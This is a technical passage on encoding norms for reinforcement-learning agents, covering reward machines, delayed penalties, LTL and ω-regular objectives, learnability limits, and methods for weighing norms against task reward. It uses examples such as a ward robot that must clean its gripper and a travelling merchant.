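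Counterfactual experience is easy to add because these networks usually train on random samples from a store of past steps, and the designer can add the invented steps to that store. An earlier version of the method, from 2018, gave each machine state its own network. In the water environment the two versions performed about equally, but the single network had to be larger, with three layers of 1,024 units instead of six layers of 64. With ten independent norms, the earlier version would need 1,024 networks.

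A table has separate entries for clean and dirty touches from the start, but a network has to learn to separate them, and a single "duty pending" input among thousands of pixel values is easy to overlook at first. Until the network uses that input, its estimate for touching is roughly an average over both cases. A ward robot that chooses uniformly among its available actions touches the patient with a dirty gripper in exactly five runs out of six. With a penalty weight w, its average reward for a touch is 10 − 5w/6, which is negative if w is above 12. A network that has not yet learned to use the machine state would then learn to avoid touching anybody, and would collect few clean touches from which to learn the difference. Counterfactual experience would help because it supplies clean and dirty touches in equal numbers.

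The trained network also can't use the input for the eleventh norm until it has trained with that norm in force. Toro Icarte and colleagues say they don't know how to train a policy that generalises to reward machines it has never encountered.

### Penalties that arrive late

In the ward, the penalty comes one step after the robot skips the dispenser. For other duties, the delay is much longer. Suppose a robot must report an injury at the nurses' office before it leaves the building. It passes the office without reporting on step 10, and the machine outputs a penalty of 100 only when the robot leaves on step 60. This delay causes two separate problems.

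One reason an agent may learn to break a norm is that discounting makes a delayed penalty too small when the agent decides what to do. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 100 that arrives 50 steps later is worth 0.9⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 0.5 at the office door. If the delay from stopping to report lowers the discounted value of the robot's other rewards by more than that, the optimal policy is to walk past. Neither more training nor potential-based shaping will change this, since shaping preserves the optimal policy. The designer has to increase the penalty or the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the same penalty is worth about 60.

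The other problem is credit assignment, working out which earlier action caused a reward or penalty. One-step Q-learning moves the penalty back by one action per run, so the penalty takes at least 50 runs to reach the decision at the office. Learning from several steps at once, as De Giacomo and colleagues did in their restraining-bolt experiments, reduces the number of runs. So does shaping, which would reward the report in the step where the robot makes it.

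Credit assignment also depends on the machine state. Without it, the learner can't distinguish the runs in which leaving brought a penalty from the others, so it spreads the penalty over all of them.

### Can the network remember for itself?

A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, so in principle it could learn to remember whether the robot has cleaned its gripper. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested what learned memory needs to work. They trained five memory architectures and a memoryless network, each with and without two kinds of exploration bonus, which reward the agent for observations that are new within the episode. They ran each combination ten times. No agent received the state of a reward machine as input.

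One task, like the ward norm, requires remembering only a single fact. The agent starts near an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. When agents could see only a small area around themselves and had no bonus, three architectures (GRU, LSTM and RetNet) scored about 50%, which is chance, and none learned the task in 30 runs. With one of the bonuses, they scored between 91% and 98%. The agents could evidently store the fact, but without the bonus they had not learned to go and look at the object and use what they saw.

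In another task the agent must find an invisible path to a goal, and stepping off the path sends it back to the start. Without a bonus, the memory architectures succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. With the bonus, GatedDeltaNet, a recent design, rose from 17% to 63%, while GRU rose only from 14% to 18%. The memoryless network fell from 6% to almost zero because it could not remember what it had explored.

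Adding a reward machine's state to the agent's input would help in the corridor task but not in the invisible path task. For the corridor, Malegaonkar and colleagues give a reward machine that stores which object the agent saw, the fact the agent needs. For the invisible path, a machine with a single state is enough to define the reward, because the reward depends only on reaching the goal. Adding that state to the input would give the agent no information. Similarly, a norm's machine stores the history the norm depends on, and the agent still has to remember whatever else its task requires.

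### When a small penalty stops all learning

In a version of the same experiment that is closer to following a norm, Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 from the reward for every step off the invisible path. Without an exploration bonus, success fell to 0% for every architecture. The agents learned to stay on squares known to be safe until the episode ended after 128 steps, and they never reached the goal in 20 million steps of training.

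Malegaonkar and colleagues' claim that the penalty is avoidable and leaves the optimal policy unchanged is true only for an agent that knows the path, which changes every episode. An agent that has to find the path will sometimes fall, but the penalty is small. With a bonus, GatedDeltaNet fell about seven times per episode, which reduced its reward by 0.05, and it earned the goal reward of 1 in more than half of its episodes. Standing still was therefore a very poor policy, and the agents kept to it only because they had never received the reward for finishing.

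Either bonus solved the problem, even though one of them added only 0.3 times as much reward per step as the penalty subtracted. With either one, the agents first reached the goal within 10,000 steps.

A matching penalty in the corridor task did not cause this damage. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the agent having no state where it can wait without penalty, but their appendix describes an action in that task that carries no penalty. A more likely reason is that a random guess at the junction is right half the time, so the agent gets the reward early whatever it does.

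A reward for harmless behaviour can have the same effect. In another version, the agents earned a tiny amount each time they returned to a square they had already visited. Collecting it for ever would be worth at most 0.16, far less than the 1 for reaching the goal, yet success without a bonus still fell to between 2% and 7%. Unlike the merchant in the earlier example, who stayed with the bandits because the reward for compliance made staying the best policy, these agents got stuck even though reaching the goal was worth more. Checking the optimal policy is therefore not enough to rule out this kind of failure.

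With the penalty, falls per episode dropped to zero and stayed there. If falls were norm violations, a graph of violations alone would show perfect compliance, and a reader could easily misinterpret the result. The learning curves for task success and episode length show that the agent had stopped attempting the task.

Exploration bonuses are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded every step of progress along the path, the memory architectures averaged 49% without a bonus and 39% with the larger of the two bonuses. For an agent under norms, a bonus for new experiences also rewards a first violation.

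## Norms that apply for ever and what learning can guarantee

Every episode in the ward example ends with a touch or a step limit, so the automaton's final state shows whether the robot kept the norm. A robot that works in the ward for years has no last step, so "never touch a patient with a dirty gripper" applies to every future step. One dirty touch proves that the robot has broken the norm, but no number of clean touches proves that it has kept it. For "clean the gripper again and again", written G F cleaned, a finite record can't prove that the robot has kept the norm or broken it. A robot that hasn't cleaned for a month may start again tomorrow, and one that cleaned a minute ago may never do so again.

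### Automata for runs without an end

An automaton for such norms has to accept or reject a run based on what keeps happening in it. The simplest test is the Büchi condition, under which the automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. For G F cleaned, two states are enough. The automaton moves to the accepting state whenever the robot cleans and to the other state otherwise. For the ward norm, the three-state automaton still works if "no duty pending" and "duty pending" are accepting, because a run stays in those two states for ever exactly when the robot never violates the norm.

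Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every norm. Suppose a robot that leaves service must go to its charging bay and eventually stay there for good, written F G docked. An automaton for this norm would have to reach an accepting state after a long enough stay in the bay. If the robot kept leaving and returning for long enough stays forever, the automaton would reach accepting states infinitely often, so it would accept a robot that never stays for good.

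The Rabin condition handles this case with pairs of transition sets, where each pair has a bad set and a good set. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. The charging bay needs only one pair, in which steps outside the bay are bad and steps inside it are good. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula, and one method for resolving conflicts between norms uses them.

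However, they are a poor basis for rewards. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing one pair, rewarding its good transitions and penalising its bad ones. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample on a grid of four cells. In the charging robot's version, two of the cells are bays and one is forbidden, and the robot must settle in either bay without ever entering the forbidden cell. A move from its starting cell takes it to one of the bays at random. If it then stays there, it always keeps the norm. But each bay has its own Rabin pair, so a reward based on one pair covers only one bay. A robot that lands in the other bay will try again, and may enter the forbidden cell. If both outcomes of a move are equally likely, its best chance of settling in the rewarded bay is two in three.

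Limit-deterministic Büchi automata have a single accepting set, so the designer does not have to choose a pair. They have an initial part and a final part, which contains all the accepting states. The labels determine every transition except the jump from the initial part to the final part. For the charging bay, the automaton stays in its initial part until it jumps to the accepting state "settled", where it remains as long as the robot is docked. If the robot leaves after the jump, the automaton fails permanently.

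In the product, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the world's. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a guess about the future. An agent that jumps too early fails that run but can guess better in the next episode. Nondeterministic Büchi automata in general are unsuitable because they may require guesses that only an agent that knew the future could make well. Carefully built limit-deterministic automata avoid this problem and can still express every LTL formula.

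### Why discounting works against these norms

As with the unreported injury, discounting makes late penalties too small to affect early choices. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 at step 20 counts as 0.9²⁰ × 10 ≈ 1.2 at the start of the run. Just before a violation, the robot still faces the full 10, so the harm comes from early choices that make a later violation unavoidable, such as not refilling the dispenser. Even a robot that violated the norm at every step from step 100 onwards would lose less than 0.003 in total, as valued at the start.

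Raising the penalty or γ is enough when the delay before a violation is limited, but not when a run has no end. With γ = 0.9, multiplying the penalty by 100 gives a violation 44 steps later about the same weight as the original one had. For any fixed penalty and γ < 1, there is a delay beyond which a violation hardly counts.

Raising γ doesn't help at all with a choice that Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe. In a ward version, the norm is G F cleaned and the robot earns 1 for each cleaning. It can commit itself to the dispenser, where it can clean at every second step for ever, or to a bedside spray, which would let it clean at every step. There is a 20% chance that the spray is broken, and then the robot can never clean again. The values are:

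dispenser: 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 5.3

spray: 0.8 / (1 − γ) = 8

The agent chooses the spray and breaks the norm in one run out of five, although it could have kept the norm with certainty. The spray has the higher value whenever its chance of working is above 1/(1 + γ), about 0.53 here, so a higher γ makes the risky choice slightly more attractive. Voloshin and colleagues state the threshold as 1/2, its limit as γ approaches 1. The norm requires only that the cleaning never stops, but the reward also depends on how often the cleaning happens.

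### Reward schemes that ignore speed

Hahn and colleagues add an exit state to the product. At each accepting step, the run moves to the exit with a small probability 1 − ζ. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, with no discounting. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches the exit with probability 1, while a run with only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is close to zero if ζ is close enough to 1. The expected reward is therefore roughly the probability of keeping the norm. As *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) points out, the learner does not have to identify the parts of the product where it can keep the norm for ever, so ordinary model-free methods work.

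Hahn and colleagues prove that the scheme selects a policy with the highest possible probability of keeping the norm if ζ is above some threshold. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) · f < d

where d is the gap in that probability between the best policy and the next best, and f is the largest expected number of accepting steps, under any policy, before the run settles into its final pattern. If d is 0.01 and f is 50, ζ must be above 0.9998. A designer can't calculate this in advance, because both numbers depend on the unknown transition probabilities. The exception is a norm that the agent can keep with probability 1, for which any ζ works.

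That exception holds in theory, but a learner works with estimates. In one test, Hahn and colleagues gave the agent two routes, one with accepting steps all the way to a dead end and one that led to permanent compliance. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two equally good after 20,000 episodes. If a run has 20 accepting steps before it fails, then at ζ = 0.5 its chance of reaching the exit is within a millionth of 1, too close for a learner to distinguish from full compliance. On 21 small models of 3 to 122 states, a model checker, which computes the probabilities from the full model, confirmed the learned results.

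A high ζ delays the reward. At ζ = 0.9998, the agent earns it after 5,000 accepting steps on average. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) identify this delay as the method's drawback because it requires long episodes. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, they propose a reshaped reward that is equivalent to discounting with a biased discount factor.

Without discounting, the agent also has no reason to act now. Cleaning at once and cleaning after a one-step wait both lead to the exit with certainty, so they have the same value in the table. If the agent always breaks the tie by waiting, it never cleans. The 2018 software avoids this by choosing at random among the best actions.

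Bozkurt and colleagues keep discounting but use two factors. The agent earns 1 − γ_B in an accepting state, where the discount factor is γ_B, and nothing in other states, where the factor is γ. As both factors approach 1, γ has to do so much faster, so that

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0

The value of a policy then approaches its probability of keeping the norm, and above some γ′ the optimal policy maximises this probability. As with ζ, the theorem doesn't specify γ′.

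They avoid γ = 1 because Q-learning may then settle on a wrong answer. If the agent is in a trap that it can't leave and where it earns nothing, each undiscounted update moves the trap's entry toward its own current value. If the table starts at 1, the entry stays at 1, and the trap looks as good as permanent compliance. The exit scheme is open to this error because it has no discounting.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. In one grid world, the shortest route to safety carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the robot learned a longer route without that risk. In another, a robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger. If it woke the baby, it had to notify an adult. The duty to notify has no deadline, like the duty to report an injury in G(injured → F reported). The product had 940 states, and the learned policy followed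 the required order of visits.

Voloshin and colleagues use a single factor and apply it only in accepting states, a method they call eventual discounting. The agent earns 1 at the first accepting visit, γ at the next, γ² at the one after that, and so on, regardless of the time between visits. Their guarantee is a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the highest possible probability of keeping the norm:

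shortfall ≤ 2 · log(1/γ) · O

O is the largest expected number of visits to accepting states, over all policies, in runs that eventually break the norm. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.21 · O, which gives no useful guarantee once O reaches 5. At γ = 0.999 it is 0.002 · O. With finitely many states and actions, O is finite, but the designer doesn't know its value. In continuous worlds it can be infinite, because some policies comply for arbitrarily long before they fail. Since time outside accepting states is not discounted, the warning about traps applies here too.

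All three schemes choose the dispenser over the spray:

| Scheme | Dispenser | Spray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discounting, γ = 0.9 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Exit state, any ζ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 8 |

Voloshin and colleagues also extended counterfactual experience to these automata, including the jumps. For learners that need whole runs, they replay each run from every starting state of the automaton. This clearly sped up learning in every environment except a driving simulator. They judged the final policies by their behaviour, because outside finite worlds nobody has a good way to compute the probability that a policy keeps such a norm.

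Unlike the normative restraining bolt, these schemes treat a norm as either kept or broken over the whole run, so after one dirty touch the robot has no reason to avoid the next. They also leave out the robot's own task, and they need additional methods to rank several norms that apply for ever.

### What no learner can guarantee

The unknown thresholds reflect a more general limit on learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked for which formulas a learner can be *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The designer picks a margin ε and a failure probability δ. In every possible world, the learner must then output a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps it takes may depend only on ε, δ, the formula and the size of the world, and may grow only polynomially as the world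 gets larger or as ε and δ get smaller.

They proved that this is possible only for formulas that can always be judged true or false from the first H steps of a run, for some fixed H. These include "clean in each of the next two steps" but not "always", "eventually" or "again and again".

An example with three places shows why. A robot stands in a corridor with two unmarked buttons. Each press of one button opens the way to a clean room with probability p, and each press of the other drops the robot into a contaminated room with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The norm is never to enter the contaminated room, and the robot must keep pressing buttons. If it knew which button was which, it could keep the norm with certainty.

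If it has pressed N times and nothing has happened, it knows no more than at the start. The probability of this is (1 − p)ᴺ. Whatever it then picks, there is an arrangement of the buttons for which it is wrong at least half the time. Its chance of failure is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ / 2 in one of the two arrangements, and keeping that below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, in this kind of world with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more and more steps to succeed 90% of the time.

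Trapasso and colleagues give a PAC guarantee for QR-Max, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it concerns discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, p at one in a million and a penalty of 10 for entering the contaminated room, always pressing the wrong button lowers the expected discounted reward by about 0.0001. That policy is near-optimal within a margin of 0.01, although a robot that keeps pressing will eventually enter the contaminated room with probability 1. A PAC guarantee on discounted reward therefore doesn't ensure that the agent will keep a norm that applies for ever.

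In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied how to translate a formula into a reward. The designer must choose the reward without knowing the transition probabilities, and the best policy for the reward should also be a best policy for the formula whatever those probabilities are. Alur and colleagues proved that for some LTL formulas no reward machine with discounting achieves this on the original world. Changing the world, as the exit state does, gives the designer more freedom, but even then no translation of "always" or "eventually" into discounted reward ensures that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the norm.

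This second result matters more in practice, since learners usually stop at a nearly optimal policy. It is plausible because bounded rewards far in the future add little to the discounted total. If rewards lie between −10 and 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, two runs that are identical for 200 steps differ in value at the start by at most 20 × 0.9²⁰⁰ / 0.1, or about 0.00000014. Yet one run may keep the norm for ever while the other breaks it at step 201.

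### Average reward

Without discounting, an agent can maximise its average reward per step over an unending run, so that step one million counts as much as step one. But no finite number of events affects this average, so a penalty of 10 for a single dirty touch would not change it. For the average to reflect a single violation, the reward must depend on the past. For the ward norm, a reward machine can give 1 per step until the first violation and 0 ever after. The average is then 1 for a run that keeps the norm and 0 for one that breaks it, so the expected average equals the probability of keeping the norm for ever.

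An ω-regular norm is one that an automaton on infinite traces can express, which includes every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every such norm can be translated into average rewards if a reward machine supplies the reward, but that no translation works for all of them if the reward depends only on the current step. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy even in worlds where the agent can end up in separate regions with no way back. These results settle two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open.

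The translation removes the unknown threshold for ζ or γ, but the learner still converges only in the limit, as Yang and colleagues' theorem requires. Its policy will eventually be right, though nobody watching can tell whether that has happened yet, so the training time needed remains unknown.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses the average-reward approach for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. It uses Büchi automata whose guesses the agent can make without knowing the future. Alongside the norms, it covers mean-payoff objectives, which are ordinary long-run average rewards, and this brings it closer to the situation of a working robot that has a job to do as well as rules to follow.

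### When to use a finite horizon

For most norms, a designer should make the run finite and the deadlines explicit, since a robot's shift, a customer's complaint and a delivery all end. If a shift has 480 steps, whether the robot has obeyed "never touch with a dirty gripper during the shift" is known by step 480, and the PAC guarantee applies again. The discount factor must fit the length of the shift. At γ = 0.999, a penalty at step 480 keeps 62% of its size.

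"Again and again" should become a fixed limit, such as "at least every 50 steps", wherever someone can justify a number. Each failure then happens at a definite step, and the reward machine can penalise it there. Regulators already tend to write norms with limits like this, such as the two working days for acknowledging an emailed complaint. Voloshin and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation, in which the system must behave in a certain way for a long but finite time.

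If each training run ends with the shift, a robot may learn to leave an injury unreported when the shift ends. To prevent this, the designer can carry the automaton's state over to the next shift, so that the duty to report remains pending, and train on sequences of several shifts, so that the robot receives the penalty for neglecting it.

An unending formulation is worth the trouble when the main danger is a permanent trap, such as damage that would stop the robot from ever cleaning again, and no natural period is long enough to reveal it. If the designer is confident that the agent can keep the norm with certainty, the exit state is the safest choice in theory, because any ζ then works. In practice, a high ζ still separates good routes from bad ones more reliably. Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities also helps. In the corridor, if p is at least 0.01, 230 presses are enough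 to tell the buttons apart with 90% probability.

A finite guarantee covers only one run, and the chance of at least one violation grows with the number of runs. A robot that works three shifts a day and breaks the norm in one shift out of 1,000 has a two-in-three chance of breaking it at least once in a year. To reduce that chance to 1%, the designer needs a failure rate of about one shift in 100,000, and should set the margin ε accordingly before training starts.

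## Setting the weight of norms against the task

If the ward robot starts at the door, it cleans its gripper before touching the patient when the penalty weight w is above 1.9. If it is already at the bed and still has to clean its gripper, touching the patient at once is worth 10 − w and going back to the dispenser is worth 7.29, so it goes back only if w is above 2.71.

The gap between the two thresholds matters when something unexpected happens. With w = 2.3, the robot goes from the door to the dispenser and keeps the norm in every ordinary run. If a nurse wheels it to the bed first, it touches the patient with a dirty gripper, because the return for doing so is 7.7 and the return for going to the dispenser first is 7.29.

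Both thresholds come from one formula. If the touch earns R and compliance delays it by k steps, the robot complies if

w > R · (1 − γᵏ)

Cleaning delays the touch by k = 2 steps at the door and k = 3 at the bed. If it delayed the touch by 20 steps, the weight w would have to exceed 8.8. If the hospital raised the reward for urgent patients to 100, the thresholds would become 19 at the door and 27.1 at the bed, so a weight of 5 would be too low even though the norm was the same.

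Below the threshold, the robot violates the norm and incurs the penalty. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.8 increases the penalty for each dirty touch but doesn't change what the robot does. In a larger world, the gain from a violation varies by situation, so raising the penalty first eliminates the violations with the smallest gain.

### Four ways to set the balance

A fixed penalty is one of four common ways to weigh a norm against a task. They lead to different behaviour even in the ward:

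| Method | What the designer sets | Robot starting at the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | the weight w | always dirty below 1.9, always clean above |
| Limit on expected violations | for example, 0.1 per run | dirty in 10% of runs |
| Strict priority | a ranking, norm before task | always clean, whatever the touch earns |
| Barred actions | no touching while the duty is pending | always clean, in training too |

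Fixed penalties are the easiest to use, because the agent still learns from a single number and any standard learning method works, but the weight is hard to choose. A very large penalty can teach an agent to do nothing. *NormGym* (2026) tested deep Q-learning agents that had to work out a norm from the sanctions they saw. Advancing the goal earned 10, breaking the norm cost 20, a collision cost 5 and each step cost 0.1. On layouts the agents had not trained on, the two network designs completed the task in only 3.0% and 11.3% of episodes, and each succeeded on both the task and the norm in 2.0%. The agents often waited, which may explain the low figures.

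In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) advises against penalties altogether. If the task reward has no upper bound, the agent might find a reward large enough to justify a violation whatever the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation does not help either, because it also removes negative rewards and leaves a second violation unpunished. The argument about unbounded rewards is correct but does not apply to the ward, where a touch never earns more than 10. Any weight above 10 makes a dirty touch worse than idling, though the designer has to know the bound to choose the weight.

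Work on safe reinforcement learning usually turns the balance into a constraint. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) gives the standard form:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) < L

J_r is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost, and L is the limit on J_c. If each violation has a cost of 1, L limits the expected number of violations. The standard form discounts costs as well as rewards, so late violations count little toward the limit.

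The usual solution is a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty weight during training while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent stays within the limit. *ILCL* (2025), which infers temporal rules from demonstrations, applies this method to the product of a constrained decision process and a formula's automaton. It also converts the evaluation of a whole run into costs for single steps, so the learner gets feedback before the run ends.

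Suppose the hospital allows an average of 0.1 undiscounted dirty touches per run. The best policy then goes straight from the door to the bed with probability 0.1, and earns 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.46 on average. The adjusted weight settles at 1.9, where the clean and dirty runs are equally good for the robot. A learner that picks one fixed action per state can't mix the two runs, so it switches between always clean and always dirty as the weight crosses 1.9.

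People can debate a limit, as a hospital might debate allowing one dirty touch per thousand visits, and that figure keeps its meaning when the task reward changes. But the robot will commit as many violations as the limit allows whenever they increase its task reward. An average also doesn't show which patients are affected. Skipping the dispenser gains more when it saves a longer delay, so the robot would concentrate its violations on patients in the beds farthest from the dispenser.

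Under strict priority, no gain in task reward can make up for a worse result on the norm. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such rankings from axioms about preferences, and in them even an "infinitesimal increase" in the top objective outranks a large increase in the next. A learner can implement this with two tables, one for expected violations and one for expected task reward. In each state, it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one among them with the highest expected reward. When the robot is at the bed with its duty pending, touching causes one violation and leaving causes none, so the robot leaves no matter how much reward the touch would earn.

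The size of the penalty no longer matters. Neufeld (2022) proved in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that changing it multiplies every policy's violation total by the same factor, so the policies' ranking by violations stays the same. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in runs that are sure to end, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts in full.

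With two tables, the update to the reward table should assume that the agent will next take the action the ranking would permit. The ordinary Q-learning update instead assumes the highest-reward action, which can trap the robot in a loop. Going from the door to the bed then appears to be worth 9, because the update assumes a dirty touch on arrival. It also appears to involve no violation, because the robot could still turn back. So the robot goes to the bed, where the ranking rules out the touch, and leaves again. From the dispenser, the bed again appears to be worth 9 and cleaning only 8.1, so the robot goes back and forth forever and never treats anybody.

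Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods of this type sometimes failed to reach the goal, and the ward shows one way this can happen. They also describe the earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, but some did have guarantees. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that their algorithms converge to policies that respect the ranking.

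The most direct method is to remove forbidden actions from the agent's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the shield, a program built automatically from a temporal-logic formula and a rough model of the environment. In the ward, the shield only has to block *touch* while the automaton is in "duty pending". The robot then follows the norm from its first training step, whereas a robot that learns from penalties usually has to break the norm to learn the penalty.

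The main drawback of shielding is that it needs a model of the environment. The automaton alone is enough to detect the dirty touch, but other violations become unavoidable long before they happen. If a robot must report an injury before its shift ends, the shield needs the model to determine when the office becomes too far away to reach in time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for small grid worlds. It generates the model, computes the risk of every action in every state, and, at each training step, masks the actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

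The effect of barring forbidden actions depends on when the barring starts. Neufeld tested this on a miniature version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze. Eating the game's one ghost earned 200 extra points, but the norm forbade it. A separate program, called a normative supervisor, could remove forbidden actions during the test games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
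| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No norm | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Learned the norm in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Forbidden actions removed after training | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The agent in the third row had learned to rely on eating the ghost and lost that option at the last moment. Neufeld compares it to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there, and has to turn back. In this small game, agents that learned the norm through a weighted sum ended up with the same policy as agents that learned it through strict priority.

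Barring forbidden actions suits norms that nobody would ever want the agent to break. It works less well for back-up duties, because an agent that can't commit a violation can't practice making up for one. It also works less well for norms that sometimes conflict, because every available action may then be forbidden. Alcaraz adds that a supervisor that checks only the present step can allow a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

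### Computing the smallest penalties

A designer can also combine strict priority with fixed penalties by ranking the norms and using a program to find the weights that enforce the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt.

One approach treats each norm as a separate objective that gives −1 for every violation. The agent's own reward for the task is another objective, always ranked last. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest discounted number of violations of the top norm, then, among the policies that tie, the lowest number for the next norm, and so on. The task reward decides among the policies that still tie after the last norm. Such a policy always exists. If every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, the norms don't need to be ranked against each other.

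In the ward, each policy starting from the door has a pair of values, its discounted violations and its reward. The clean run has (0, 7.29), the dirty run (0.9, 9) and idling (0, 0). For a weight w, a policy's total is its reward minus w times its violations. The dirty run is best for small weights and the clean run for large ones. Idling is never best. The policies that are best for at least one weight make up the convex hull. Convex hull value iteration, an algorithm from 2008, finds them all without trying every weight. It works backwards from later states to earlier ones, as ordinary planning does, but keeps a set of value pairs for each state instead of one number.

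A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, then finds the smallest penalties that make the target policy win:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N, such that the target's total is at least ε above every other total on the hull, and every rᵢ is above 0

For the ward, the condition is 7.29 ≥ 9 − 0.9w + ε. With a margin ε of 0.09, the smallest weight that satisfies it is w = 2.

To keep the program small, Neufeld and colleagues apply this condition only to the states in which a run can start. The ward robot starts at the door, so the program finds a weight just above 1.9, although the robot would need 2.71 at the bed. This is sound as long as the model includes everything that can happen to the robot. If the model left out the nurse who wheels the robot to the bed, the designer should include the state at the bed as a possible start.

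In a test of the method on the travelling merchant, the top norm required the merchant, after being at home, to reach the market before sundown. The second norm forbade dangerous areas, although every route to the market crossed one. The computed penalties were 15.5 for the sundown norm and 57.5 for the danger norm. With these penalties, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, arrived in time, and went around the second area although the route through it offered more resources.

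The danger norm ranks below the sundown norm but has the larger penalty, because the size of a penalty depends on how strongly the agent's other rewards and penalties work against the norm, not on how important the norm is. The danger norm works against the task, so its penalty has to outweigh the extra resources beyond the second area. The sundown norm favors the same behavior as the task, since the merchant makes its money at the market, so its penalty only has to cover the amount by which the danger penalty exceeds the earnings from the trip. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the trip to the market earns 45 and entering the first dangerous area incurs a penalty of 57.5. Staying at home is then better by 12.5, so any sundown penalty above 12.5 makes the merchant travel.

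The same danger norm needed a penalty of only 2.9 when the bolt paired it with the duty to give up goods after an attack. The merchant then presumably had little reason to enter a second area, because it would have lost its goods there. The right penalty for one norm therefore depends on which other norms are in force. Inferring the ranking from 15.5 and 57.5 would reverse it, so an auditor should ask for the ranking itself.

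This precision takes a lot of computing time. Finding the two merchant penalties took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory, for a map small enough for table-based learning. In the worst case, the hull contains as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state, and each added norm multiplies the number of states in the product.

Separate tables for each norm should also allow a norm to be suspended without retraining, by setting its weight to zero. In the test, the merchant was allowed to extract wood only after 15 steps. It passed the first tree, extracted from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. This may not work as well when the benefit of suspension comes several steps later, because the tables appear to hold values for continuing under the trained policy. For a ward robot trained with the norm, the task table would value moving from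 the door towards the dispenser at 7.29 and towards the bed at only 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56, since under the trained policy the robot would turn back and clean. The robot would therefore still clean first after the norm is lifted.

### The car that stays in the garage

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues object to strict priority, including their own earlier use of it. Suppose a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of one, so if staying in the garage carries none, strict priority keeps the car parked, however small the risk and however much the passenger would benefit from the trip.

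The objection rules out giving norms strict priority wherever the task carries a risk that doing nothing avoids, which is true of most work outside a simulation. A limit on expected violations avoids the problem because the designer can allow, say, one collision per million trips. A fixed penalty also avoids it, because the car makes the trip if the trip is worth more than the penalty times the probability of a collision.

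Alcaraz keeps the ranking and adds a margin. His system, π-NoCCHIO, has simulated stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, argue over whether a norm applies in the current state. A learning agent then receives a signal for each violation, separate from its task reward, and uses the two-table method. In the tolerant version, the agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest possible, and then picks the one with the highest reward. Alcaraz's example has three actions:

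| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Strict priority picks a. With a margin of δ = 0.3, actions a and c remain and the agent picks c. Even a margin of one in a million would let a car leave the garage. The margin also protects against estimation errors, since a strict agent would discard a good action over a difference of 0.001 between two imperfect estimates.

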